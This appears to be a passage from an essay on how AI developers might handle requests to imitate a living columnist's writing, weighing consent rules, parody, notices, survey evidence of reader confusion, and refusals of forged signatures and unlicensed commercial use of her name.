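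A writer's style consists largely of habits that other writers share and are entitled to use. The columnist did not invent short opening sentences, and she probably learned to end on an overheard remark by reading somebody else. In 1908 Marcel Proust published newspaper pastiches of several French authors, including the critic Émile Faguet, who was alive at the time. Under a rule requiring consent, Faguet could have stopped the pastiche of his work. A young journalist who had absorbed the work of a dozen columnists would not know whose permission she needed, and established writers could refuse permission to parodists and critics they disliked. The rule would also be easy to evade, because a user who couldn't ask for the columnist by name could ask for short sentences, complaints about the bus company and a closing remark overheard in a queue.

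One answer to this is that a chatbot can produce far more imitation than an apprentice can. Proust wrote a handful of pastiches, whereas a cheaply fine-tuned model can produce thousands of pages. That is a good reason for treating some products differently, but not for requiring a license for the style itself. The federal bill's rule for voice tools suggests a narrower approach. A developer could require a living writer's consent for any product built mainly to imitate that writer or marketed under the writer's name, while still allowing ordinary requests for a style. The columnist would then control such products, and students and novelists could still borrow her habits.

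### Five requests

Suppose a developer receives five requests that involve the columnist. For written text, it could ask these questions in order:

1. Will anyone apart from the user see the output? If not, allow it.
2. Is it parody, criticism or fiction, presented so that readers can tell? If so, allow it and use surveys to improve the presentation. A product sold under her identity does not qualify.
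3. Does it sign her name or sell something under her identity? If so, require her consent.
4. If it does none of these things, how many readers of similar outputs form a false belief about her? Let the answer decide what notice, if any, the output needs.

A cloned voice needs a different order, with consent first, because the user can play the file to anyone. Parodies would need an exception.

| Request | Rule | Survey evidence |
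|---|---|---|
| A style exercise | Allow | Irrelevant |
| A labelled parody | Allow | Should inform the label |
| An unsigned public column | Allow with a notice if readers need one | Should decide |
| A message signed as the columnist | Refuse without her consent | Irrelevant |
| A paid adviser with her name | Refuse without her consent | Irrelevant to permission |

As an exercise, a student asks for 300 words in the columnist's style to see how she builds a paragraph. He knows that she didn't write them, and nobody else will read them, so there is no audience to survey. The developer usually can't check what he does with them afterwards. If he posts them, they become a public column, and the developer's terms should tell him what notice he needs to include.

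Survey evidence should inform the decision whether to allow a labelled parody, but not settle it. If 6 in 100 readers of a spoof think the columnist approved it, the developer can move or reword the label and test again. Refusing would be reasonable only if most readers were still mistaken after several attempts. A very high figure might also mean that the piece wasn't recognisable as a parody at all, in which case it should be treated like the public columns.

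**An unsigned public column.** The column includes no claim about who wrote it, so whether it misleads depends entirely on what readers conclude. Of the five requests, only this one should be decided by survey evidence. The developer can't survey readers about every column, but it can test a sample of similar ones and set a rule for all of them. Suppose it requires the whole interval for net confusion to fall below 10 points. The short AI label in the earlier example would fail because its interval reached 14, so the developer would have to try another notice. If no notice worked, it could decline to write columns that the user said he would publish unsigned.

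A court applying *Rogers* might not hold the man liable, since he made no explicit claim. A developer can reasonably be stricter, because it is asking only for a line of text, and adding one would do little harm to the column.

**A message signed as the columnist.** The user wants an email to the library's director, signed with the columnist's name, saying that she supports the closure. The signature is a false statement whether or not the director believes it, so the email would be unacceptable even if a survey showed that such emails rarely fool anyone. The columnist's consent would change the answer, because drafting letters at her request is an ordinary job for an assistant. The developer might accept access to her email account as evidence of consent. A letter from her in a novel is fiction, so the developer would have allowed it under the second question.

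**A paid adviser with her name.** An entrepreneur wants to sell a writing coach that carries the columnist's name and comments on drafts as she might. Even if a survey showed that every subscriber understood she had no part in it, the company would still be using her name as a brand and selling her identity without permission, and New York's statute would probably apply. Superhuman faced this complaint over Expert Review. A general writing coach that mentions her columns as good examples doesn't need her permission, because it uses her name only to refer to her.

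If she agrees, the developer should find out exactly what she agreed to. Under the version of the federal bill introduced in May, a living person's licence for a digital replica would have to be written, signed and reasonably specific about the intended uses, and could last no more than ten years. Those terms are also sensible for imitation of someone's writing, since a columnist who is happy for a chatbot to comment on drafts may not want it to write columns. Surveys become useful again once she has signed, because the company can use them to test whether its advertising leads subscribers to believe that she reads their work herself.
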